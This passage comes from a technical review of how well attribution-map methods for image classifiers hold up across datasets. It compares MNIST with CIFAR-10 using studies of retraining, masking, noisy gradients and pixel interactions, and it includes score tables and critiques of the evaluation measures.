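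Karimi and colleagues also included a dummy method called Identity as an upper bound. It returns the network's prediction as its explanation, so any treatment has the same effect on both, and the correlation between the two effects is exactly 1. Identity is useless to a person who wants to know why a network chose "frog", and they warn against choosing a method by this measure alone.

### Weaker links in the best networks

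None of the four methods came close to this ceiling. The correlation between effects on predictions and effects on maps reached at most about 0.5. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, it tended to rise with the networks' accuracy but fell again in the top 1%. Grad-CAM did worse, although it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, which randomises a network's weights.

Karimi and colleagues describe much the same pattern on all four datasets. They do not report that the link weakens steadily from MNIST to CIFAR-10, although the insertion scores might lead one to expect it. They show the correlations only in plots, so small differences between datasets are hard to judge, but a collapse like LRP's or DeepLIFT's in the insertion test would probably have stood out. With the architecture fixed, the accuracy band seems to have mattered at least as much as the dataset.

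A correlation alone does not show that the maps follow the predictions, because a training setting can change both independently. To separate the two routes, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions:

1. Compute each network's map for its own prediction and correlate the effects on maps and predictions, as before.
2. For each image, shuffle the predictions among the networks, so that most networks receive another network's prediction.
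3. Recompute each map for the prediction that the network received, and correlate the effects again.

Shuffling breaks the link between a network's map and its own prediction. Any correlation that survives is interpreted as a direct influence of the training settings on the maps. The drop in correlation roughly measures the influence that passes through the prediction.

This drop was large for Identity but much smaller for the real methods, and the gap grew as the networks became more accurate. With SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the settings' influence on the maps was mostly direct. The direct influence also grew in the best networks, more so on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are most likely to deploy the most accurate networks.

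The shuffling may exaggerate the problem on MNIST. In the top band, every network is at least 97% accurate, so any two of them must agree on at least 94% of the test images. If the method explains only the predicted class, swapping predictions between such networks usually leaves the class, and therefore the map, unchanged. The drop in correlation would then be small even for an excellent method. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-10, where the best networks misclassify more than 40% of images and can therefore disagree much more often.

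The networks in a top band also differ little in their predictions. Correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies, so this could account for some of the fall in correlation among the top 1%.

The more fundamental dispute is whether a direct influence is a fault. Karimi and colleagues argue that someone who wants to understand a prediction should want most of the influence on the map to pass through that prediction. But a different optimiser can lead a network to rely on different pixels and still give the same answer, as in the example with *a* and *b*. An accurate map would then change even though the prediction did not. The experiment shows that maps contain a lot of information that the prediction alone does not determine, but not how much of it is noise and how much describes the network. Karimi and colleagues call the shuffling an approximation and limit their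 conclusions to the settings and small networks in this collection.

### Retraining on slightly different data

Leaving some images out of the training set is a smaller change than using a new optimiser. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, divided the training data into equal parts and trained several networks, each with a different part left out. For every image, they compared the map from the network that had not seen it with the maps from the networks that had. A network that has learned general features of sneakers should produce much the same map for a particular sneaker whether or not that picture was in its training set.

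They measure the distance between two maps as 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their scores. The first of their two measures, MeGe ("mean generalizability"), uses only pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the maps)

The second, ReCo ("relative consistency"), also uses pairs in which exactly one network is right. Since their predictions conflict, their maps should be further apart. ReCo looks for the distance that best separates these pairs from the pairs that are both right:

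ReCo = largest value of (share of agreeing pairs below the cut-off + share of conflicting pairs above it − 1)

If all agreeing pairs have distances below 0.4 and all conflicting pairs have distances above it, ReCo is 1. If the two groups have the same distribution of distances, ReCo is about 0. ReCo comes closer than MeGe to the full requirement, because a method that always gives the same map gets a perfect MeGe score but a ReCo of 0.

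Fel and colleagues used versions of ResNet-18 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with accuracies of about 92% and 78%, respectively. For CIFAR-10 they also trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does.

| Method | MeGe: Fashion-MNIST | MeGe: CIFAR-10 | MeGe: CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo: Fashion-MNIST | ReCo: CIFAR-10 | ReCo: CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
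| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient×input | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

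(Higher is better. With the stated distance, MeGe could not fall below 0.5, so the published scores must involve some other scaling. They are still useful for comparing methods.)

Only Integrated Gradients and gradient×input did much worse on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which Fel and colleagues warn can inflate their MeGe scores. On Fashion-MNIST, this multiplication gives the dark background attributions near zero in every map, so maps from different networks look alike. The plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the pixel values, scored 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST and improved to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Much of the apparent fall for Integrated Gradients therefore seems to come from the loss of the dark background.

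The ReCo results are similar, with five of the seven methods scoring higher on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. This kind of agreement doesn't necessarily get worse on more complex images, even when the networks are less accurate.

Switching to 1-Lipschitz networks of similar accuracy raised ReCo for the gradient from 0.15 to 0.81 on the same photographs. These networks also had only three convolutional layers and one dense layer, so some of the improvement may come from their shallower design rather than the Lipschitz guarantee. Grad-CAM++, however, got worse on both measures.

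Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, is another way to make maps steadier. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found that it made attributions more robust on smaller datasets, but the advantage disappeared on larger ones. Improvements to the network on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to a larger dataset such as ImageNet.

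Fel and colleagues also damaged their networks by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. A removal-based correlation similar to Sensitivity-n hardly changed on ImageNet, because a map can correctly describe a network that has learned nonsense. These scores therefore measure different senses of agreement, and poor training is likely to lower MeGe and ReCo more than the removal-based correlation.

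Maps can also change when researchers retrain a network on the same data with a different random seed. Unterthiner's collection cannot isolate this effect because its seed is fixed, and neither can experiments that change the training images. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, conclude that no single measure fully captures sensitivity to the seed. They recommend correlations for comparing many designs and box plots for examining one model in detail.

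### Which parts of the image move the prediction and the map

Retraining many networks takes a lot of computation, so other researchers keep one network and change the image. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan asks whether the parts of an image that most affect the prediction also most affect the attribution map. Unlike a removal test, this test uses the attribution scores only to measure how much the map changes.

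The test divides each image into segments of about 50 pixels, which gives 15 segments for an MNIST digit and 20 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. It then hides random combinations of segments 5,000 times, and computes a new prediction and a new map each time. Each segment receives two totals:

prediction total = Σ (1 − |P − Pᵢ|) · Mᵢ  
map total = Σ ρ(e, eᵢ) · Mᵢ

P and Pᵢ are the network's confidence for the original and masked images, e and eᵢ are the attribution maps for those images, and ρ is the rank correlation between the maps. Mᵢ is 1 if the segment stays visible in trial i and 0 otherwise. A segment gets a high prediction total if the prediction stays steady when the segment is visible, and a high map total if the map stays steady. The final score is the rank correlation between the two lists of totals. A score of 1 means both lists rank the segments in the same order, and a random map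 should score about 0.

Tan applied this to 1,000 images per dataset, using a small four-layer network for MNIST (98.5% accurate) and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (93.2%). On MNIST, almost every method averaged above 0.6. Every method scored lower on CIFAR-10. LRP dropped from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than random, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052. DeepLIFT did best, at 0.351.

The overlap between the most sensitive segments shows the same pattern. On MNIST, the segment that most affected the prediction also most affected the map in around 80% of cases for every method except Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, LRP's rate of such matches fell to the level expected by chance. For DeepLIFT, at least two of the top three segments matched on more than 40% of photographs, compared with about 5% for random picks from 20 segments. The gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients had at least one match in the top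 three on more than 60% of photographs, a weaker result because the rate for random picks would be 40%.

LRP's sharp decline is hard to see in individual images. In Tan's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer, LRP matched the prediction better than any other method.

Part of the general fall probably comes from the way the test hides segments. It sets their pixels to zero, which normally means black on MNIST. Hiding a segment that contains only background therefore leaves the image unchanged, along with the prediction and the map, so the two lists match on such segments almost automatically. Photographs have few such segments. The random maps in Tan's comparison don't reveal this problem, but an edge detector would, because its output also stays the same when the image does.

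This cannot explain why DeepLIFT did much better than LRP on the same photographs. Tan also ran a test that avoids blank backgrounds by switching off groups of weights in the network instead of parts of the image. The test used 100 images and 10,000 random masks for each layer.

| Method | Score on MNIST | Fall from MNIST to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.29 | 0.27 |
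| DeepLIFT | 0.2–0.3 | 0.10 |
| LRP | 0.2–0.3 | 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.2–0.3 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.13 |

From MNIST to CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT's score again fell the least, while LRP's ended near the random level. However, all the scores were already low on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 scores cover only some of the ResNet's layers. The methods did better on early convolutional layers than on fully connected ones, so a score averaged over layers also depends on the network's design.

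Low accuracy is unlikely to have caused the fall in scores from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Tan's MobileNetV3 was 97.7% accurate on photographs of German traffic signs, nearly as accurate as the MNIST network. Yet the attribution methods scored about the same as on CIFAR-10, except for the plain gradient, which did even worse. The fall could still be due to the photographs, the deeper networks or the masking.

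For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scored best, while DeepLIFT lost its lead and was among the weaker methods. The 21 people who rated the maps also preferred those from Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Tan takes this as a sign that the measure fits human intuition, but people can prefer maps for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Different images with similar outputs

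Hiding segments of an image or adding random noise often changes the prediction as well as the image, so a change in the attribution map is hard to interpret. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, show this with a CIFAR-10 photograph. Uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased that to 85%. The copies still looked much like the original. If their maps differ from the original's, the difference may reflect a real change in the network's behaviour.

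Kiourti and colleagues therefore define two images as similar only if they are close together and the logit for the predicted class differs by no more than a limit δ. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such images:

OSR = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖

where g(x) is the map for the original image and g(x̃) the map for a similar one. Lower is better. To find similar images, they train a small generator network for each original, using about 1,500 copies of it. The training rewards images that look like the original and keep its label. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

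OSR was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays with networks that were 99.1%, 83.9% and 94.5% accurate. For each dataset, a second network was trained for only one or two passes through the data, reaching about 69%, 57% and 77%. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the more and less accurate networks. An older measure, which compares the attribution maps of nearby images without requiring similar logits, ranked them differently. On CIFAR-10, it placed Integrated Gradients last for the more accurate network but fourth for the less accurate one.

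Kiourti and colleagues present the OSR scores in bar charts without numerical values. In their discussion, they describe Integrated Gradients and gradient×input as low in robustness but high in fidelity, which they measured with a removal-based correlation. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity. They also tested LRP and DeepLIFT but do not single out either, so the study adds little to Tan's finding that DeepLIFT performs better than LRP on CIFAR-10.

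OSR also cannot show whether maps become less consistent from MNIST to CIFAR-10, because the distance in its formula depends on the scale of the scores and the number of pixels. Doubling every score doubles OSR, and a map of zeros would get a perfect result. Unless the maps are on a common scale, the ranking of the methods may partly reflect the size of their scores. This could also help explain why the ranking stayed the same for good and bad networks.

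The outputs are also less alike than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues chose a limit of 5 for their example images. If one logit falls by 5 and the others stay the same, a probability can drop from 99.9% to 87%. As printed, the training formula encourages a fall of that size, while a separate term preserves the label. A method that reports weaker support for the class in such an image is responding correctly, but OSR penalizes it for the change.

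## Why scores fall on more complex images

Research on attribution suggests four main reasons why scores might fall on photographs: they lack MNIST's black background, their pixels depend more on one another, gradients are noisy, and the networks differ. Each reason leads to different predictions, so experiments can at least partly tell them apart.

### Black backgrounds

Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all multiply some measure of the network's response by the pixel's distance from a reference value:

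gradient×input: Rᵢ = (xᵢ − 0) · gradient at the image  
Integrated Gradients: Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average gradient along the path  
DeepLIFT: Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · multiplier

If black has the value 0 and the reference image is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so its score is exactly zero, even in an untrained network. Ancona and colleagues point out that LRP, like gradient×input, implicitly uses zero as its reference.

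Most of an MNIST image is background, so these methods find the digit's outline very easily. Suppose 150 of an image's 784 pixels contain ink, and a map gives those pixels random positive scores and every other pixel zero. Deleting the 150 highest-scoring pixels erases the whole digit. With a map that scores every pixel at random, the same number of deletions would remove only about 29 ink pixels. The first map would get a much better deletion score, although neither map contains any information about the network.

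With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero. Few pixels in a photograph are exactly black, but those that are may belong to the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale, whose black parts Integrated Gradients failed to highlight. Changing the reference to another colour only moves the problem to pixels of that colour. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that nearly black pixels also get scores close to zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) recommends Expected Gradients, which uses many references so that no single colour automatically scores zero.

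Input normalisation changes the effect. Researchers often subtract an average brightness *m* from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation *s*, so the network receives z = (x − m)/s. The gradient with respect to z is *s* times the gradient with respect to x, which gives

gradient×input after normalisation: zᵢ · ∂y/∂zᵢ = (xᵢ − m) · ∂y/∂xᵢ

The implicit reference is now the average brightness instead of black. For MNIST, *m* is about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the first factor is −0.13 for the background and up to 0.87 for ink. Background pixels can now get nonzero scores, but these are usually small.

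Normalising the images has no net effect on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores if the researcher also normalises the black reference image. If the reference is instead zero on the normalised scale, it is dark grey, and the black background no longer scores exactly zero. Two studies that report a "zero reference" may therefore score the background of a digit differently.

The advantage also depends on the replacement value. In the linear-model results in *Back to the Baseline*, methods that compare the image with black have an advantage when the test also uses black. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the model's output changes on average by half the pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's value. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad then perform best. A black pixel with a large weight matters in the noise test, so a score of zero would be wrong.

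Black backgrounds can make some maps look better than they are on MNIST, but they don't explain why all the methods lost similar amounts on the insertion test by Bodria and colleagues. If black backgrounds caused most of the fall, methods that multiply by the pixel value should lose the most on CIFAR-10. But in that test, SmoothGrad, which doesn't multiply by the pixel value, lost about as much as LRP and more than Integrated Gradients. Fel and colleagues did find the expected pattern when they compared maps from retrained networks.

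The type of background also affects attribution maps, though more complex backgrounds do not always make them worse. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added small artificial lesions to images of smooth random noise and to slices of brain scans. They used the same lesions, image size and network design for both. Networks trained to distinguish images with two lesions from images with none reached 98% accuracy on noise and 94% on brain scans.

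Guided Backprop mostly reproduced the background, and its maps looked clearer on noise than on brain scans. The gradient and the basic LRP rule gave clearer maps on brain scans, even though the network was slightly less accurate on them. But these two methods also marked lesions that did not exist, mostly on scans of healthy brains. These results are good evidence that the background alone can change a map, although brain scans are much more uniform than CIFAR-10 photographs.

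### Redundant and interacting pixels

An attribution map gives each pixel one number, but the effect of removing a pixel can depend on which others remain, as in the max(*a*, *b*) example. The interaction is stronger in a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two pixels is on and 0 otherwise, a relation called XOR ("exclusive or"). If both pixels are on, turning off either one raises the output by 1, which suggests a score of −1 for each. But turning off both leaves the output at 0, so the scores should add up to 0 rather than −2, and no pair of scores can meet both conditions.

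Photographs probably contain more of these dependencies than digits do, but nobody knows the true relations among their pixels. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, therefore built 21 datasets from logical formulas. Each formula combined AND, OR or XOR gates, and most datasets also included inputs that had no effect on the correct answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets, and based their main results on networks that reached 100% accuracy.

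The researchers counted how often an input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. They also tested for leakage, where the choice of which irrelevant inputs to hide gives away the class, much as a greyed-out digit does in ROAR. They hid the low-scoring inputs and trained a new network on what remained. If that network gave different answers for the same visible relevant inputs, it must have been using the irrelevant ones.

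| Method | Needed input scored too low | Leakage through irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 11% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% | 24% |
| Deconvnet | 32% | 8% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 11% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 6% |
| LRP | 46% | 31% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 22% |

(Averages over the datasets for networks with 100% accuracy; lower is better. The first column gives both classes equal weight.)

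Of the 14 methods, Integrated Gradients ranked needed inputs too low least often, but it still did so in about a quarter of cases. Every method performed poorly on XOR. Many showed no leakage on the simpler datasets, but all could leak on the datasets that mixed all three kinds of gate. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that this lowers trust in all the methods in complex cases, though they suspect that the larger size of these datasets also contributed.

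Some results improved as the datasets grew more complex. The methods missed needed inputs less often when every example, rather than every class, counted equally. Redundancy, where any one of several inputs is enough for the answer, also seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. Many methods made more errors when the answer needed several inputs together, although Grad-CAM made more when any one was enough.

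These results are hard to apply to photographs. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR is rare in images, because an object is usually a combination of parts (AND), each of which can take several forms (OR). On datasets with only AND and OR gates, Integrated Gradients had the best average rank. The logical formula also describes the task, and the network may not follow it exactly. Even a perfectly accurate network can let an irrelevant input shift its logit slightly, and a map that shows this shift describes the network correctly.

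A direct test for photographs would be to remove many different sets of pixels and find the additive map that best predicts the effects. Any remaining error must come from interactions between pixels, and no attribution method with one score per pixel could predict those effects more accurately.

### Noisy gradients

Training controls a network's predictions more tightly than its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* with an argument about softmax. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

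Suppose an image has two pixels with values *a* and *b*, and the logits are 2*a* for "cat" and *b* for "dog". Adding 10*b* to both logits leaves the network's predictions the same, but changes the gradient for "cat" from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so *b* now looks like the more important pixel. Subtracting the average gradient over the classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest for DeepLIFT's scores, removes the effect of the added term and gives (1, −0.5) in both cases. Many studies explain a single logit without this subtraction.

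The argument shows that gradients can be meaningless, not that they are in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that gradients look sensible when the logits also reflect how likely an image is within each class. They tested this by training networks with an extra penalty, called score matching:

penalty = average of (sum of the logit's second derivatives + ½ · squared length of its gradient)

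Making the first term negative turns training images into local peaks of the logit, so adding noise to an image lowers the logit. The second term keeps the gradient small. The experiment also included a network trained with only the gradient-size penalty, one trained to push the first term in the opposite direction ("anti-score matching"), and an ordinary ResNet-18 for comparison. On CIFAR-100, the four networks were between 72% and 78% accurate, and the ordinary ResNet-18 was the most accurate.

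One study scored gradient maps by replacing the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measuring how much accuracy remained. Maps from the score-matched network and the network with small gradients did best, and those from the anti-score-matched network did worst. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10.

Networks with smoother gradients might simply be less affected by missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used each of the four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace, but always tested the same ordinary network. The ranking stayed the same, and gradients from the score-matched network even identified unimportant pixels in the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

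This is strong evidence that changing the training can raise a gradient map's score even when the images and attribution method stay the same. But the best explanation of a network comes from a different network, which is odd, so the test may favour maps that follow the visible structure of the image. In the similar test by Tomsett and colleagues, an edge detector did better than methods designed to explain the network.

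Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this structure directly. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images make up only a tiny, roughly continuous part of all possible images, called the data manifold. From any realistic image, small changes in a few directions, such as making a stroke thicker, lead to other realistic images. These directions form the tangent space. The measure is the share of an attribution map's length that lies in this space:

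share = length of the part in the tangent space / length of the whole map

If the map is (3, 4) and only changes along the first axis keep the image realistic, the share of the map's length that lies along realistic directions is 3/5 = 0.6. A random map has an expected share of about √(k/d), where *k* is the number of realistic directions and *d* is the number of input values.

Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to generate MNIST-like digits with ten known directions. They estimated 144 directions for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 averages below come from the maps they showed in a user study.

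| Map | MNIST-like digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gradient×input | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The gradient's share was about three times the random level on digits but about 1.3 times on photographs. This fits the idea that gradients are noisier on CIFAR-10, but Bordt and colleagues also used different networks for the two datasets and obtained the directions differently. Gradient×input declined much less, and its share of 0.43 on CIFAR-10 was still about twice the random level. In the user study, people judged that gradient×input highlighted the object better than the gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons and preferred the gradient in 36.

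During training on the digits, the share of the gradient that lay in the tangent space started at the random level and rose quickly. It then fell, and the gradients became noisier, as the network fitted its labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline and raised the final share to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a network can classify every image correctly even though about half its gradients lie entirely outside the tangent space.

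They also enlarged the digits to 256×256 pixels, which adds inputs but no realistic directions. The share fell for every method. Higher resolution alone may therefore make gradients noisier, although the switch from a small network to a ResNet-18 could also have contributed.

A high share does not prove that an explanation is good. Bordt and colleagues note that a random map from within the tangent space looks structured but contains no information about the network. On the digits, a ranking based on the tangent space alone even beat all the attribution methods on ROAR. They still argue that a useful map must lie in this space. That is reasonable if the aim is to give people an explanation they can understand, but a network may respond to patterns that look like static, and a faithful map of that network should look noisy.

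### Accuracy and architecture

Networks for photographs usually have more layers and make more mistakes than networks for digits, and both differences can affect attribution scores. If accuracy were the main cause, making a network more accurate on the same images should raise its attribution scores.

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, using three 80-class subsets of ImageNet. On each subset they trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. They saved each network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

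The predictions were explained with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which groups a network's internal features into recurring "concepts" and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. For Grad-CAM, the correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the resulting change in output showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures.

By contrast, removing CRAFT's most important concepts had a larger effect as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, both with and without retraining. VGG16 showed no clear improvement. Part of the increase may come from the measure rather than from better explanations, because a more accurate network can lose more accuracy when important information is removed.

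During training, Grad-CAM's maps for VGG16 and ResNet50 became more concentrated, but also more sensitive to small changes in the image. According to the study's abstract, sensitivity fell in the more complex networks as training progressed, but in the detailed results it rose with accuracy. The more concentrated maps did not consistently have better correlation.

Göller and colleagues did not test LRP, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, which trace a prediction all the way back to the pixels. Accuracy may matter more for these methods than for Grad-CAM, which stops at the last convolutional layer and so avoids much of the gradient noise that builds up between there and the pixels.

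A harder task can also change a network even when its architecture stays the same. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They found that networks trained to separate similar classes lost accuracy faster, but they did not test any attribution methods.

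### Separating the method, the model and the measure

The attribution method gives black pixels scores of exactly zero and limits each pixel to one score. Gradient noise comes mainly from the model and its training, as do differences in accuracy and depth. The accuracy ceiling and the choice of replacement value come from the measure used to evaluate the attributions.

Another problem with the measure is that its test images are unnatural, which affects insertion more than deletion. *Back to the Baseline* reports that, for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. This could help explain why insertion scores fell so much on photographs, since a blurred photograph with scattered sharp pixels resembles little in the training set, while a blurred digit on black still resembles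 a digit. Choosing a different replacement value would not fully solve the problem, because none of the existing ones that *Back to the Baseline* examined both removed information well and kept the images natural.

Several experiments control for some of these causes:

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budding and colleagues | Lesions, image size, network design | Background | Some maps became clearer, others less clear |
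| Srinivas and Fleuret, second test | Images, network tested | Network that supplied the gradients | Gradients from networks trained to be smoother scored better |
| Bordt and colleagues, enlarged digits | Digits | Resolution, network | Every method's share in the tangent space fell |
| Göller and colleagues | Images, architecture | Stage of training, and so accuracy | No consistent trend in Grad-CAM's correlation |
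| Karimi and colleagues | Architecture | Dataset, and so accuracy | Similar patterns from MNIST to CIFAR-10 |
| Gevaert and colleagues, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Image size, network design, minimum accuracy | Image content | DeepLIFT beat random maps on every SVHN measure; the best method on CIFAR-10 depended on the measure |

Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments provide the clearest evidence that the model contributes to the lower scores, because they used the same images and attribution method throughout. The comparison between SVHN and CIFAR-10 suggests that image content matters too, but it cannot show whether content affects the maps directly or changes what the network learns. These effects are hard to separate because a network has to be trained on photographs before anyone can explain how it classifies them.
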